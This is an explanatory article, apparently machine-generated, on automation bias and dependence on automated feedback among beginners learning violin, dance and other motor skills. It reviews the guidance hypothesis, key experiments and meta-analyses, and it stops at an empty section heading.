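# Automation bias and dependence on automated feedback in beginners learning music and other physical skills

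## How machines correct learners, and the terms used to study it

Automated feedback is information about a learner's performance that a device or program produces without a human judge. Beginners in music, dance, sport and surgery now get it from phone apps, cameras, wearable sensors and simulators, often while they are still moving. It is appealing because a music teacher may hear a pupil for only half an hour a week, while a phone can monitor all the practice in between.

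A beginner practising the violin alone might use a phone app that shows the score and turns each note green when it falls within the app's limits and red when it falls outside them. After a red note, she shifts her finger and tries again, and after a month she sees far fewer red notes. She may well have learned to play in tune, but she may also have learned to depend on the colours, some of which may have been wrong.

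### From a sound to a red note

When a learner bows a note, a microphone picks up the sound and a program compares it with a target. The program then applies a tolerance (the margin within which a note counts as right), and the screen shows the result as a colour.

Software detects pitch by estimating how fast the sound wave repeats. One common algorithm, YIN, compares the wave with a delayed copy of itself and looks for the delay at which the two match best. The A that orchestras tune to repeats 440 times a second (440 hertz, or Hz), so its delay is about 2.27 thousandths of a second. Cantus, a web-based singing trainer, detects pitch this way, according to *A Survey on 30+ Years of Automatic Singing Assessment* (dos Santos and Masiero, 2026).

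When the exercise is a single note, the target is a single number. In a whole piece, the program must also track which note the player has reached. "Score following" software does this by lining up the incoming sound with the written notes. Violy, the practice app that conservatory violinists used in *Exploring the impact of AI-assisted practice applications on music learners' performance* (2025), works this way.

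Now suppose the score calls for that A and the beginner plays 446 Hz. Musicians measure such errors in cents, with 100 to the semitone and 1,200 to the octave. The scale is logarithmic because equal musical intervals are equal ratios of frequency, so the same 6 Hz would count for about twice as much an octave lower. Here

1200 × log2(446/440) ≈ 23.4

and the note is about 23 cents sharp. An app with a tolerance of 20 cents turns it red. With a tolerance of 30 cents the same note turns green. Neither colour is a malfunction: somebody chose a number, and the colour alone does not reveal which. Cantus gives full marks for any pitch within a third of a semitone, about 33 cents, so a singer who produced 446 Hz for 440 would score ten out of ten.

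The colour also omits much of what the program has computed. A note 21 cents off appears in the same red as one 80 cents off, and the player cannot tell from the colour alone which way to move the finger.

A camera-based system can follow the same four steps. *Rhythm Is a Dancer* (Eska, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkeletonDance, a system for beginners who lose the beat. A webcam tracks 33 points on the dancer's body 20 times a second. The program uses the hip, knee and ankle points to compute one number, which peaks when the dancer lifts a leg. Every practice dance has a leg lift on the first beat of the bar, so the program counts a bar as out of rhythm if the peak comes elsewhere. After three such bars in a row, it adds a clapping sound to the music on every beat, as a dance teacher might. At the tempo of the song in the study, a bar lasts about 2.4 seconds, so a dancer can be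 off the beat for about seven seconds before the clapping starts.

The cello app in *Real-Time Cellist Postural Evaluation With On-Device Computer Vision* (Wang et al., 2026) has a tolerance in time, showing a written correction only after a posture fault has lasted five seconds so that the text does not flicker. In surgical training, the sensor may be in the handles of a simulator, and the target may be a path through a virtual body. The target can also be learned from data instead of written as a rule. *Effects of AI-based real-time feedback* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research in physical education, includes systems that compare a pupil's movement with learned patterns.

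Final feedback tends to be brief. According to *Profy* (2026), a paper on piano practice, many prototypes and commercial tools offer correctness marks or overall summaries, which often leave learners to work out which short passages need attention.

### The vocabulary

Intrinsic feedback is what players see, hear and feel of their own performance. Augmented feedback is whatever a teacher or a machine adds to that. Automated feedback is augmented feedback from a machine, with no person judging the performance.

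Researchers divide augmented feedback by its content. Knowledge of results (KR) concerns the outcome, such as "23 cents sharp" or "50 milliseconds late". Knowledge of performance (KP) concerns the movement that produced the outcome, such as the angle of the bow or the choice of finger. *The Role of Augmented Feedback on Motor Learning* (Moinuddin, Goel and Sethi, 2021) illustrates the difference with golf. An instructor who tells a student that the ball went into the right-hand rough gives KR, and one who says the backswing was short gives KP. The distinction is less clear when the movement is itself the goal, as Eska and colleagues point out. This is often the case in dance.

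Music does not fit this scheme neatly. *Sensor-based augmented visual feedback for coordination training in healthy adults*, a review of systems that turn sensor data into pictures, found mostly KP, and explains that somebody who throws a ball can see where it lands without a sensor. A violinist can in principle hear whether a note is in tune, but Heyen, Gleicher and Sedlmair (2026), in *Make the Unhearable Visible*, argue that untrained ears miss many small deviations, and that a player may hear that something is wrong without hearing what. For a beginner, the app's KR therefore replaces a part of intrinsic feedback that has not developed yet. Most of the experiments on dependence examine whether the app's KR helps that part develop or leaves it unused.

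Feedback also differs in timing. Concurrent feedback arrives during the action and terminal feedback after it. Violy offers both. One mode shows the player's pitch against the score in real time, and another shows red highlights and marks out of 100 at the end, for qualities such as intonation, rhythm and tempo. Most research on instruments involves concurrent feedback. In *Technology-mediated feedback in instrumental music practice, performance, and learning*, Zhang and Liu (2026) found it in 18 of the 26 research records they described.

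### Why a good practice session proves little

Researchers distinguish performance, which is what a learner does at a given moment under given conditions, from learning, which is a change that lasts beyond that moment and those conditions. They measure learning with a retention test or a transfer test, both given without feedback. A retention test repeats the practised skill after a delay, while a transfer test uses a new version of the skill, such as a different melody. *The effectiveness of different attentional foci*, a review of research on learning sports skills, gives 24 hours as a common minimum delay for a retention test, and *From generative-AI feedback to sport skill learning* reports a study with a delay of 14 days.

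An invented example shows what these tests add. Anna and Ben practise the same melody for a week. Anna's app colours every note as she plays, while Ben's shows him his errors only after every fifth run-through. Two days after the last session, both play the melody without the app.

| Notes in tune, out of 100 | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice, no app | 50 | 50 |
| Last practice session, with app | 90 | 75 |
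| Retention test, no app | 60 | 72 |
| Transfer test, new melody, no app | 55 | 66 |

In the last practice session Anna is 15 notes ahead, but two days later she is 12 behind. Her practice score of 90 was accurate, but it measured how well she played with the app's help.

If Anna had instead scored 85 on the retention test, constant marking would have served her better than occasional marking served Ben, but their practice scores would still be 90 and 75. Nobody can therefore tell from practice scores alone which kind of marking worked better.

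Anna's fall from 90 to 60 would not show dependence by itself, because people forget things in two days. For that reason feedback dependence has a comparative definition: a loss of performance when the feedback goes away, relative to learners who practised with less of it. Ben lost 3 notes and Anna lost 30. Even so, Anna plays better than she did before she started. Dependence does not mean that she learned nothing, only that she learned less than her practice scores suggested. (A real experiment would also need groups rather than two people, and would let chance decide who got which app.)

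Real learners have shown this reversal. *Baseline GABA+ levels in areas associated with sensorimotor control*, a study of brain chemistry and motor learning, compared people who saw feedback during each attempt with people who saw it only afterwards. The group with concurrent feedback did better in training but worse once the feedback was removed. It is much harder to say how often this happens and with what kinds of skill.

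Most research on current tools stops too early to show whether learners keep their gains without the feedback. A review by He and colleagues pooled 11 studies of AI feedback in physical education and found an average advantage of about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large. None of the pooled outcomes came from a delayed retention test or a transfer test. The results also varied so much that the review's predicted range for a new setting runs from a clear disadvantage to an enormous gain. The evidence for instrumental music is only slightly better. Of the 26 records that Zhang and Liu described, three reported retention in a later session and two tested learners on different pieces. It was not always clear whether the feedback was off during these tests.

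In the SkeletonDance study, dancers practised for 15 minutes with clapping as feedback, then danced to the whole song without it. They said the clapping had helped them find the beat again and made them feel more secure, but their measured rhythm was not significantly better than after practice with a video alone. This shows that dancers can feel helped by feedback without keeping time measurably better. The test came right after practice, so it provides little evidence of what the dancers retained the next day.

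### Needing the feedback and believing it

The app has been right so far, but suppose the violinist fingers a perfect A on her D string and the note turns red, perhaps because of another sound in the room. She can check her note against the open A string next to it, which should sound the same. If she ignores the open string and moves her finger, she shows automation bias, which means relying on an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking other available evidence. A dancer who is two bars off the beat but hears no clapping from SkeletonDance may likewise take the silence as proof of being in time.

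Automation bias is a different problem from dependence, and a learner can have either one alone. A learner who depends entirely on an app that is always right may play badly without it. Another may play well without the app but still defer to it whenever it contradicts her ear. One of the five dance teachers whom Eska and colleagues interviewed worried that users would come to rely too much on a system's presence, a concern that would apply even to a perfect system.

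Researchers test for dependence by switching the feedback off, and for automation bias by leaving it on but making it wrong. False feedback about the outcome is called erroneous knowledge of results (KR).

Both problems involve self-assessment, a learner's own judgement of how well a performance went and what was wrong with it. Laboratory researchers usually measure this through error estimation, in which learners estimate their error before being told the actual one. A violinist who can tell that a note is a little sharp before she looks at the screen needs the colours less and has a reason to doubt them when they are wrong.

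### How many people practise this way

Company figures give only a rough idea of how many people learn music from apps. Yousician makes apps that use a phone's microphone to follow people playing real instruments. Its store description, reproduced on Similarweb's *Yousician* page, claims 20 million monthly users across all its apps. That total includes GuitarTuna, a tuner, and many people who use a tuner are not taking lessons from their phone. Duolingo, best known for languages, also teaches music, but its *Shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* reports 52.7 million daily users across all subjects at the end of 2025, with no separate count for music. *Exploring the impact of AI-assisted practice applications on music learners’ performance* counts nearly 50 apps in Apple's store that use AI for personalised feedback and adaptive music learning, and reports that one of them, Violin by Trala, has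 over 400,000 users in 193 countries.

Sommer (2025) reports in *Amateur music-making in Germany*, a population survey, that only 13 per cent of adult amateur musicians had taken a lesson in the past twelve months, compared with 72 per cent of those aged 6 to 15. The survey did not cover apps, but if German adults are at all typical, most adult amateurs who use one have no teacher to tell them when it has marked a correct note as wrong. Yousician advertises its piano app to self-learners with the promise that "you can always be sure you're playing right".

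Researchers disagree about the risks of feedback for these learners. According to the guidance hypothesis, frequent augmented feedback improves performance during practice but harms learning because learners come to depend on it. Others argue that beginners need frequent feedback to get started because they cannot yet find their own errors, and that the evidence for lasting harm is too weak to justify withholding it. A third group worries more about uncritical acceptance, in which learners follow whatever the tool displays, right or wrong, and stop using their own eyes and ears.

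## The case that frequent feedback makes learners dependent

For most of the twentieth century, movement researchers assumed that people would learn more if feedback were quicker, more accurate or more frequent. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) describe in *New Conceptualizations of Practice* how this belief shaped both ordinary teaching and the design of simulators. Experiments seemed to support it. People who received knowledge of results (KR) after every attempt at a simple movement improved faster than those who received it occasionally, and precise KR worked better than vague KR.

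In 1984 Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter reviewed those experiments and found that nearly all the experimenters had stopped too soon, scoring people only during practice, while they were still getting feedback. In the invented example of Anna and Ben, this amounts to comparing their practice scores of 90 and 75 and concluding that constant marking works better. Schmidt and Bjork point out that teachers easily make the same mistake, because they watch their pupils practise but often don't see them later, when they use what they practised.

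The 1984 review found a few experiments that later tested learners without knowledge of results (KR). Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) summarise them in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army. In one, from 1962, J. J. Lavery gave one group KR after each attempt, a second group only a summary after each set of attempts, and a third group both. The summary group did much worse during practice. On later days, without KR, it kept its level while the other two groups got much worse. The third group retained less than the summary group even though it had received KR after each attempt as well as the summaries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra feedback can only help.

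Two other experiments, from 1978 and 1981, gave every participant KR ten times, some on every attempt and others on one attempt in ten. The people with sparse KR were more accurate when tested without it on a later day. But they had also made ten times as many attempts, so Schmidt and Shapiro did not treat the result as settled.

The Army had a practical interest in whether frequent feedback makes learners dependent. A recruit on a rifle range can learn at once where each shot went, but in battle, smoke, dust or poor light may hide it. If recruits come to depend on the perfect feedback they get on the range, the training has failed, even if their range scores are excellent.

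### How feedback could do harm

Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis to explain these reversals. It holds that feedback benefits learners by guiding them towards the right movement. In the version that Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite tested in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (1994), feedback helps people who use it to reduce their errors but harms people who come to rely on it. Schmidt and his colleagues suggested several ways this harm might occur.

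One argument is that augmented feedback displaces attention to intrinsic feedback. A violinist hears each note and feels where her finger lands, and over time she could learn which feeling goes with which pitch. If a screen immediately shows her whether the note is in tune, she has little reason to work it out herself. Schmidt and Bjork describe frequent feedback blocking the processing of kinesthetic feedback (the feel of one's own limbs in motion), which leaves the learner poor at detecting errors. This weakness doesn't affect her playing while the screen is on, so neither she nor her teacher will notice it.

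Frequent feedback may also prompt needless corrections, because nobody repeats a movement exactly. Suppose the violinist is already aiming at the right pitch, but her finger lands in a slightly different place each time. One note comes out 10 cents sharp, so she aims 10 cents lower. Chance alone would have made the next note 5 cents flat, but with her correction it is 15 cents flat. She then aims higher, and so on.

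Some arithmetic shows the cost. Call the chance part of one note's error e₁ and that of the next e₂. If she shifts her aim by the whole of her last error, her next error is e₂ − e₁. The two parts are independent, so their variances add, and her typical error grows by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. She would have played better by ignoring the display. Schmidt and Bjork suggest that this kind of restlessness keeps learners from settling on one stable version of the movement. (A beginner whose aim really is off does need to correct it, which is why the same display can help early and hurt later.)

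Finally, the feedback may become part of the task. A learner who has always played with a moving line on the screen faces a different task when the line disappears. Chiou and Chang (2016), in *Bimanual Coordination Learning with Different Augmented Feedback Modalities and Information Types*, treat this idea as a rival theory, the specificity-of-learning hypothesis. It holds that skill stays tied to the sensory information available during practice, and that people perform best when the test resembles the practice.

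Both theories predict that performance will suffer when the feedback is removed, but they have different implications for practice. If the problem is that learners neglect intrinsic feedback, they can avoid it by practising with that feedback too. If the external feedback becomes part of the learned movement, more practice with it may increase the dependence. Chiou and Chang cite an experiment by Luc Proteau and colleagues in which people's performance fell more when they lost the feedback if they had practised an aiming movement for longer. Others have argued instead that a movement gradually becomes automatic with practice and needs feedback less.

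### The experiments behind the hypothesis

Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) tried to repeat Lavery's result with a better design. Schmidt and Shapiro's Army report gives the numbers for an experiment of the same design, almost certainly the same one. Seventy-two students each made 140 attempts to move a slide along a track in exactly one second, changing direction twice. An experimenter plotted the time of each attempt on a graph. Some students saw the graph after every attempt, and others after every 5, 10 or 15. The groups therefore differed only in how long they waited for the same information.

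The main measure was bias, meaning how far a person's average time lay from the target in either direction. Over the whole of practice it averaged 22 milliseconds for students who saw the graph after every attempt and 52 for those who waited for 15. Two days later, without the graph, the order had reversed. The every-attempt group was now off by about 51 milliseconds and the 15-attempt group by about 26, with the other two groups in between. (One sentence in the report attaches these last two figures to the wrong groups, but the rest of the account makes the order clear.)

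This pattern fits the guidance hypothesis, but it is limited evidence for it. There were only 18 students in each group, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. It did not appear on a test ten minutes after practice. On the later test, the groups differed in bias, which is the average error, but had much the same scatter, which is the variation between attempts. A violinist who plays every A 20 cents sharp, for example, has a large bias but no scatter. The experiment also gives little support to the idea of needless corrections, because the students with constant KR were only slightly more erratic than the rest during practice, and that difference could be chance.

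Students who had seen the graph after every attempt, or after every five attempts, also tended to get worse as the later test went on, "as if they were drifting off target and did not know it". This fits the idea of neglected intrinsic feedback fairly well. Schmidt and Shapiro, discussing a related experiment, concede that one or two attempts with KR may be enough to correct such a bias. But in shooting or violin playing, a steady error that the learner cannot detect is serious.

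Simply leaving out some of the KR had a weaker effect. In another experiment in the report, students made 102 attempts with KR after either every attempt or every third one, and two days later the groups did not differ significantly. Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that the task was too easy and turned to a harder one. Carolee Winstein, then a doctoral student in their laboratory, had people copy a pattern by moving a lever back and forth, changing direction at the right moments. Afterwards a computer drew their movement over the correct one.

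Winstein and Schmidt published the best-known result on reduced feedback frequency in 1990. One group got feedback after every attempt. The other got it after half of its attempts overall, nearly always at first and then less and less often. The two groups did about equally well in practice, but the group with less feedback did better on retention tests after ten minutes and two days, with a larger lead after two days.

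Winstein and Schmidt also ran a retention test with feedback after every attempt, and the group that had practised with half the feedback still did better. This test checked whether that group had done better earlier only because it was used to attempts without feedback. Feedback after every attempt should have suited the group that had always had it, so Schmidt and Bjork emphasise that a mismatch between practice and test cannot explain the result. In their view, practice needs to exercise the mental work that the test will demand, such as judging one's own movement, and this matters more than whether the two situations look alike.

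Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite tested whether the argument also applies to physical help. People practised moving to a target with either physical guidance or knowledge of results (KR) afterwards, given either frequently or on a schedule that tapered off. Frequent physical guidance led to the worst retention, and both high-frequency groups were the least accurate on the transfer test. Physical guidance is an extreme case because it prevents errors instead of reporting them. When a teacher holds a pupil's bow arm on its path, the pupil gets a smooth stroke but learns little about what a crooked one feels like or how to correct it.

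### Why feedback during the movement should be worst

All the KR in these experiments came after the movement, so people had to complete each attempt on their own. Many also had a few seconds to think about how it had gone. Schmidt and Shapiro tested whether those seconds helped people learn. In one experiment, 78 students made the one-second movement with a timer at the end of the track. Some could read the timer as soon as they finished. For others, the experimenter covered it for eight seconds, and half of these students had to guess their error before seeing it.

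Two days later, without the timer, the students who had read it immediately had a scatter of 167 milliseconds, compared with 142 for those who had waited and 103 for those who had waited and guessed. Bias was also largest in the immediate group and smallest in the group that had guessed. In a repeat with 60 students, the immediate group again did worst on average, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not significant.

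The benefit of asking students to guess their results is less certain than the harm of instant knowledge of results (KR). Asking them to guess helped in two of four experiments. One reason may be that most students who weren't asked to guess did so anyway, according to their answers on a questionnaire. If people naturally judge their own attempts when they have time, asking them to guess would add little, but instant feedback would prevent them from judging for themselves first.

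Concurrent feedback should produce more dependence than a mark at the end, on each of the proposed mechanisms. A pitch line that moves while a violinist plays shows her whether she is in tune before she can judge for herself. It prompts her to keep correcting the note she is playing, and because it is there throughout the performance, it can easily become part of what she learns. Schmidt and Gabriele Wulf reported in 1997 that concurrent feedback can speed up learning during practice and still leave people worse off once it is removed.

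Studies of two-handed coordination show the effect most dramatically. Chiou and Chang describe an experiment in which people had to move their arms at the same speed, with one arm a quarter of a cycle ahead of the other. This is very hard unaided. With a display that showed the two arm positions as a single moving dot, people managed it quite well after five minutes, but their performance collapsed when the display went off. They may have learned only how to steer the dot, and not the arm movement itself.

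*Baseline GABA+ levels in areas associated with sensorimotor control*, the brain chemistry study mentioned earlier, contains a longer and more careful comparison. Fifty-one adults turned two dials, one with each hand, to follow a white dot along a line. They made 960 practice attempts over five days. Half saw their position as they moved (concurrent feedback), and half saw their path after each attempt (terminal feedback). Everyone also took short tests with neither kind of feedback.

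| Average distance from the dot | Feedback during movement | Feedback after movement |
|---|---|---|
| First test, no feedback | 7.87 | 7.89 |
| Practice on day 5, feedback on | 0.84 | 1.80 |
| Start of day 5, no feedback | 3.88 | 2.64 |
| End of day 5, no feedback | 3.46 | 1.92 |

During practice, the group with concurrent feedback made less than half as much error as the other group, but when tested without help it made nearly twice as much. The two groups had not differed significantly on the test at the end of the first day, so the gap developed with further practice. Even so, the concurrent group had more than halved its original error.

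The researchers note that the test resembled the other group's practice, since that group was already used to moving without seeing their position. The result therefore can't show whether learners had neglected intrinsic feedback or the display had become part of the task. The distinction matters little to someone who wants to play without a screen. But the study also gives reason not to treat all frequent feedback alike. The group that did well received feedback after every attempt, and its error barely rose when the feedback stopped.

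*Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment that varied how often people received concurrent feedback. Sixty young adults tried to keep a seesaw level for 30 seconds at a time. A screen showed their balance as a moving line on all twelve practice attempts, two out of three, one out of three, or none. The next day they tried again without the feedback.

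Only the people who got feedback on two attempts out of three were steadier than before they started, both right after practice and a day later. Those who got it every time did not improve, and they got worse overnight. Those who got it on one attempt in three showed no clear gain either. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues take this as confirmation of the guidance hypothesis, but a significant gain in one group and not in another does not establish that the first group learned more. Although the four groups changed differently over time, no group was significantly better than any other on any test, and no group's advantage carried over to a seesaw that tipped sideways.

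The one-in-three group's poor results are consistent with the hypothesis, which holds that feedback is useful and that people can have too little of it. Schmidt, Young and colleagues therefore expected retention to be best at some intermediate summary length, but it kept improving up to 15 attempts. Nobody can say in advance how much feedback is best for a given skill, so the hypothesis could accommodate the best results coming from feedback on 67 per cent of attempts, on 50 per cent, or in a summary after 15 attempts. It would be in serious doubt only if people given constant feedback regularly did as well as everyone else once the feedback stopped. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues acknowledge several studies that found no difference between feedback frequencies.

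### What the view predicts for a beginner with an always-on app

Schmidt himself doubted how widely such experiments apply. In *Toward a Better Understanding of the Acquisition of Skill* (1986), he complained that his field had worked hard to become "as esoteric and as irrelevant as it can be" to practical problems. Its tasks were often movements that people could already make, and 50 attempts at one of them might reveal little about high-level skill in sport or music. He thought research on feedback was one of the more promising exceptions, because teachers have to decide when to give it. But moving a slide along a track is very different from playing the violin. A bowed note keeps sounding after the finger has landed, so the player can listen to it, while Schmidt's students had nothing similar to judge their timing by.

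Still, the view makes fairly definite predictions about the violinist whose app colours every note. While the colours are on, she should, like Anna, do better than a learner whose notes are marked less often, but she should do worse once they are off. That gap should be clearer two days later than straight after practice. Her mistakes should often come from her whole hand gradually drifting sharp without her noticing. She should also be worse at telling whether a note was sharp or flat if someone stops her and asks before the colour appears.

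The timing of feedback should matter as well as the amount. The live display in the app Violy should create more dependence than the report it gives at the end, even if a learner uses both equally often. If Proteau and colleagues are right that dependence can deepen with practice, a learner would find it harder to play without the live display after using it for a year than after a month.

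## The case that beginners need frequent feedback and that the harm is unproven

According to the guidance hypothesis, a violinist who practises with on-screen colours showing whether her notes are in tune will drift sharp without noticing once the colours are off. But if she has been playing for only three weeks, she may be unable to hear that a note is 20 cents sharp. If so, switching off the colours won't help her notice the error, and she will play the note sharp again.

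The main argument for giving beginners frequent feedback is that it provides information they cannot yet get from their own sensations. The separate argument that the harm is unproven could be right even if this one is wrong, and far more research bears on it.

### Errors a beginner cannot detect

The students who moved Schmidt's slide along a track already knew how to move an arm and only had to get the timing right. A beginner on the violin has to manage the bow, the left hand and the score at once. Leaving out some feedback makes learners think harder about each attempt, which may help when the movement takes little thought but may be too much when it already takes all their attention. If so, findings from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex skills, and the opposite could even be true.

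Some of the missing information is hard for anyone to feel. In a fast badminton stroke, finger pressure on the handle changes within hundredths of a second, and even experts struggle to explain what their hands are doing. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution tactile observation makes hidden racket-control mechanisms learnable*, recorded these pressures with a glove containing 864 sensors. They then gave 24 players, from beginners to advanced, ten minutes to practise five racket skills. A program told all the players their estimated skill level. For a randomly chosen half, it also compared their strokes with those of experts and suggested where and when to press differently and how to change the path of the hand.

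Three experts rated video clips from before and after practice, in shuffled order and without knowing which feedback each player had received. On a four-level scale, the players with detailed guidance improved by 0.72 of a level and those who saw only their level improved by 0.05. The second group improved little even though they had practised for just as long and could feel the racket just as well.

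However, the trial compared two kinds of feedback, not two frequencies. It also provides little evidence about retention, because the researchers followed only six of the guided players and none of the others. Over three sessions a day apart, these six gained an average of 0.63 of a level per session and lost 0.33, about half the gain, before the next. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the players had forgotten what they learned or had come to need the guidance.

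Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016), in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, varied the frequency directly. Twenty blindfolded adults learned an odd way of reaching for a target, rather like a boxer's hook. Sensors measured one elbow angle (E) and two shoulder angles (S₁ and S₂) a hundred times a second. A program then found the nearest point on the correct path, marked here with asterisks, and computed the distance to it in degrees:

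error = √[(E − E\*)² + (S₁ − S₁\*)² + (S₂ − S₂\*)²]

A steady tone grew two decibels louder with each degree of error. A perfect movement produced no tone, and a movement 10 degrees off the path produced one 20 decibels above the quietest sound the person could detect. Ten people heard the tone on all 100 practice attempts, and another ten heard it on every second attempt.

Both groups improved by about the same amount during practice. When they repeated the movement without the tone, immediately afterwards and again the next day, the people who had always heard it in practice made smaller errors, the opposite of what the guidance hypothesis predicts. Their movements had also tended to vary more during practice, which Schmidt would have attributed to needless corrections. Fujii and colleagues suggest that this variation may instead have helped them learn which movements made the tone louder,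 but found no significant link between how much individuals varied in practice and how well they did later.

With ten people in each group, the difference was only just significant. The researchers also did not measure how well each person could do the new movement before practice, so one group may have been better at it from the start.

Fujii and colleagues think the complexity of the task explains their result. Some participants found the task very demanding, and in earlier experiments by Gabriele Wulf and others, with a ski simulator and a soccer throw-in, people had also learned better with frequent feedback. But complexity can't be the whole explanation. In *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill*, learners who were corrected less often did better on both retention tests than those who were corrected more often. *Self-controlled and low-frequency KP feedback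 enhances gymnastics skill learning* also reports a benefit from less frequent feedback.

Perhaps the number of moving joints matters less than whether learners can find their errors without the feedback. A gymnast who lands badly knows it at once. Fujii's participants had little besides the tone to show them the correct movement, so halving the feedback came close to halving the instruction. A violinist who knows how the tune should sound is somewhere between the gymnast and Fujii's participants.

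### When the feedback is a melody

Two experiments at Queen's University Belfast tested feedback in the form of music. In *Transposing musical skill*, Dyer, Stapleton and Rodger (2016) asked 45 people to trace a triangle with the left index finger and a diamond with the right, with both fingers starting and finishing each lap together. A lap took three seconds, so the left finger had to reach a corner every second and the right finger every 0.75 seconds. Few people can feel from their hands alone whether they are keeping this four-against-three rhythm.

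One group heard a note each time a finger reached a corner, so tracing correctly played a short tune. A second group heard the tune only in the demonstration before each attempt, and a third never heard it. After 14 attempts, the first group was significantly more accurate than the third. Five minutes later, with the sound off, the first group was still as accurate as at the end of practice. Almost everyone in that group said they had imagined playing the tune.

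By the next day the melody group had lost its advantage, and most of its members could no longer remember how the tune went. Dyer, Stapleton and Rodger therefore repeated the experiment with 60 people and added a reminder (*Advantages of melodic over rhythmic movement sonification in bimanual motor skill learning*, 2017). To test whether any sound would help, they gave one group identical bursts of noise instead of the tune. That group ended practice no better than the people who heard nothing useful. The melody group again kept its advantage for five minutes and lost it overnight. But after listening to the tune for 18 seconds, without moving, they were as accurate as they had been at the end of practice. Listening to the noise bursts did not help the group that had practised with them.

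The melody group had evidently kept the skill but needed to be able to recall the tune, which is a mild kind of dependence. These learners lost more overnight than the others did but ended up level with them, whereas the guidance hypothesis predicts that they would fall behind. However, their extra feedback brought no advantage the next day without the reminder, and none on a mirror-image version of the task. All participants also saw a graph of their errors after every attempt, so even those who heard no tune had frequent feedback.

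The result contrasts with the two-handed experiments in which performance collapsed when a moving dot disappeared from a screen. Dyer and colleagues argue that the results differ because the dot merges the movements of both hands into a single shape that resembles neither, while the notes only mark moments within the movement. In an experiment by Renaud Ronsse and colleagues, which both papers cite, people learned a two-handed wrist movement faster with a visual display than with sound, but only those who had used sound maintained their performance once the feedback stopped. Sound does not always help, however, and rowers gained nothing when other researchers turned several kinds of rowing error into pitch, volume and stereo balance all at once.

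The Belfast researchers had to create a link between movement and sound that a violin already has, since each finger placement makes its own sound. Colouring notes red or green adds a visual judgement to that sound. These experiments are therefore better evidence for letting beginners hear the correct tune often than for showing them coloured notes.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Reviewers who combine experiments need a common scale, because one experiment may measure errors in milliseconds and another in centimetres. They often use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group) and reduced slightly for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

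Suppose that violinists who practise in the same way differ by a standard deviation of 10 notes out of 100 on a retention test. If less frequent feedback has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, it would raise their average score by 2 notes. A randomly chosen learner from the group with less feedback would then beat one from the other group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The invented gap between Anna and Ben was 12 notes, or 1.2 standard deviations, which is far larger than the average effect in real experiments.

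Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007), in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, pooled 40 studies on a similar scale. Reduced feedback made people less accurate during practice, by 0.21, and more accurate at least a day later, by 0.22. The guidance hypothesis predicts this reversal, but it is very small. On the later tests, the benefit of reduced feedback was 0.38 in laboratory tasks, while sport skills showed no consistent pattern. The benefit was larger, at 0.55, when people had made more than 90 practice attempts, but only about five studies went on that long.

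Even 0.22 may be too high. Marschall and colleagues found another 44 studies that they could not include because too many of the necessary figures were missing. For tests at least a day after practice, 15 of the 25 studies with usable figures supported the hypothesis, compared with 4 of the 23 without. Researchers seem to have left out the figures mostly when the results were disappointing. Marschall and colleagues also describe a 1989 experiment that reported 23 results, of which six were significant and just one confirmed the reversal, but its discussion presented that one as support for the theory.

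In a larger review, *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022) pooled 75 effects from 61 papers, with 2,228 participants. They found that reducing the frequency of feedback had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or after a delay, and that the effect did not change significantly between these points. Results varied widely between experiments, but none of the features they examined reliably explained why.

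*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* reports an analysis whose plan was registered in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient method later. The researchers found 74 eligible articles, most of which lacked necessary data. After writing to the original researchers and measuring published graphs, they obtained effects from 37 studies with 1,145 people. The advantage of less feedback was 0.06 on immediate retention tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The difference was not significant (p = .47), meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up almost half the time if the delay made no real difference. This result undermines the common claim that the harm from frequent feedback emerges only after a delay, though it does not test whether the 0.21 is itself greater than zero.

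The three reviews draw on much of the same research, so they do not independently confirm one another. In all three, most of the experiments were too small.

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will produce a significant result if the effect it tests for is real. The 37 studies had an average of 31 participants each, or roughly two groups of 15. If the true effect is 0.21, an experiment of that size has less than one chance in ten of detecting it. Reaching 80 per cent power, a common target, would require about 350 people in each group. Marschall and colleagues found no study that had based its sample size on a power calculation.

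Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 15 people in each group, the observed effect has to be about 0.75 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.21, any significant benefit found in an experiment of that size is more than three times the true effect. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2022) reanalysed related studies, on how motivation affects the learning of movements, and estimated their average power at 6 per cent. If there were no effect at all, 5 per cent of experiments would still produce significant results.

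An experiment with golf putting shows how easily a small study can mislead. McKay (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, had 56 people with little golf experience putt from behind a screen that hid where the ball stopped, so they had good reason to rely on what they were told. Half were told the ball's position after each of their 50 practice putts. The others were told after half of their putts, on a tapering schedule much like the one that had worked for Winstein and Schmidt.

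The next day, without feedback, the balls stopped an average of about 31 centimetres from the target in the group that had always had feedback and 33 in the other. By chance, the first group had been much worse before practice. After McKay adjusted for this, the group with constant feedback performed better overall, and the difference was just significant (p = .049). He then added 16 people, assigning them to even out the groups, and the difference was no longer significant (p = .265). Had he stopped earlier, he could have published a finding that constant feedback is better. *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* (2020) instead describes the effects as trivially small and the results as inconsistent with the guidance hypothesis.

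### How the guidance side can reply

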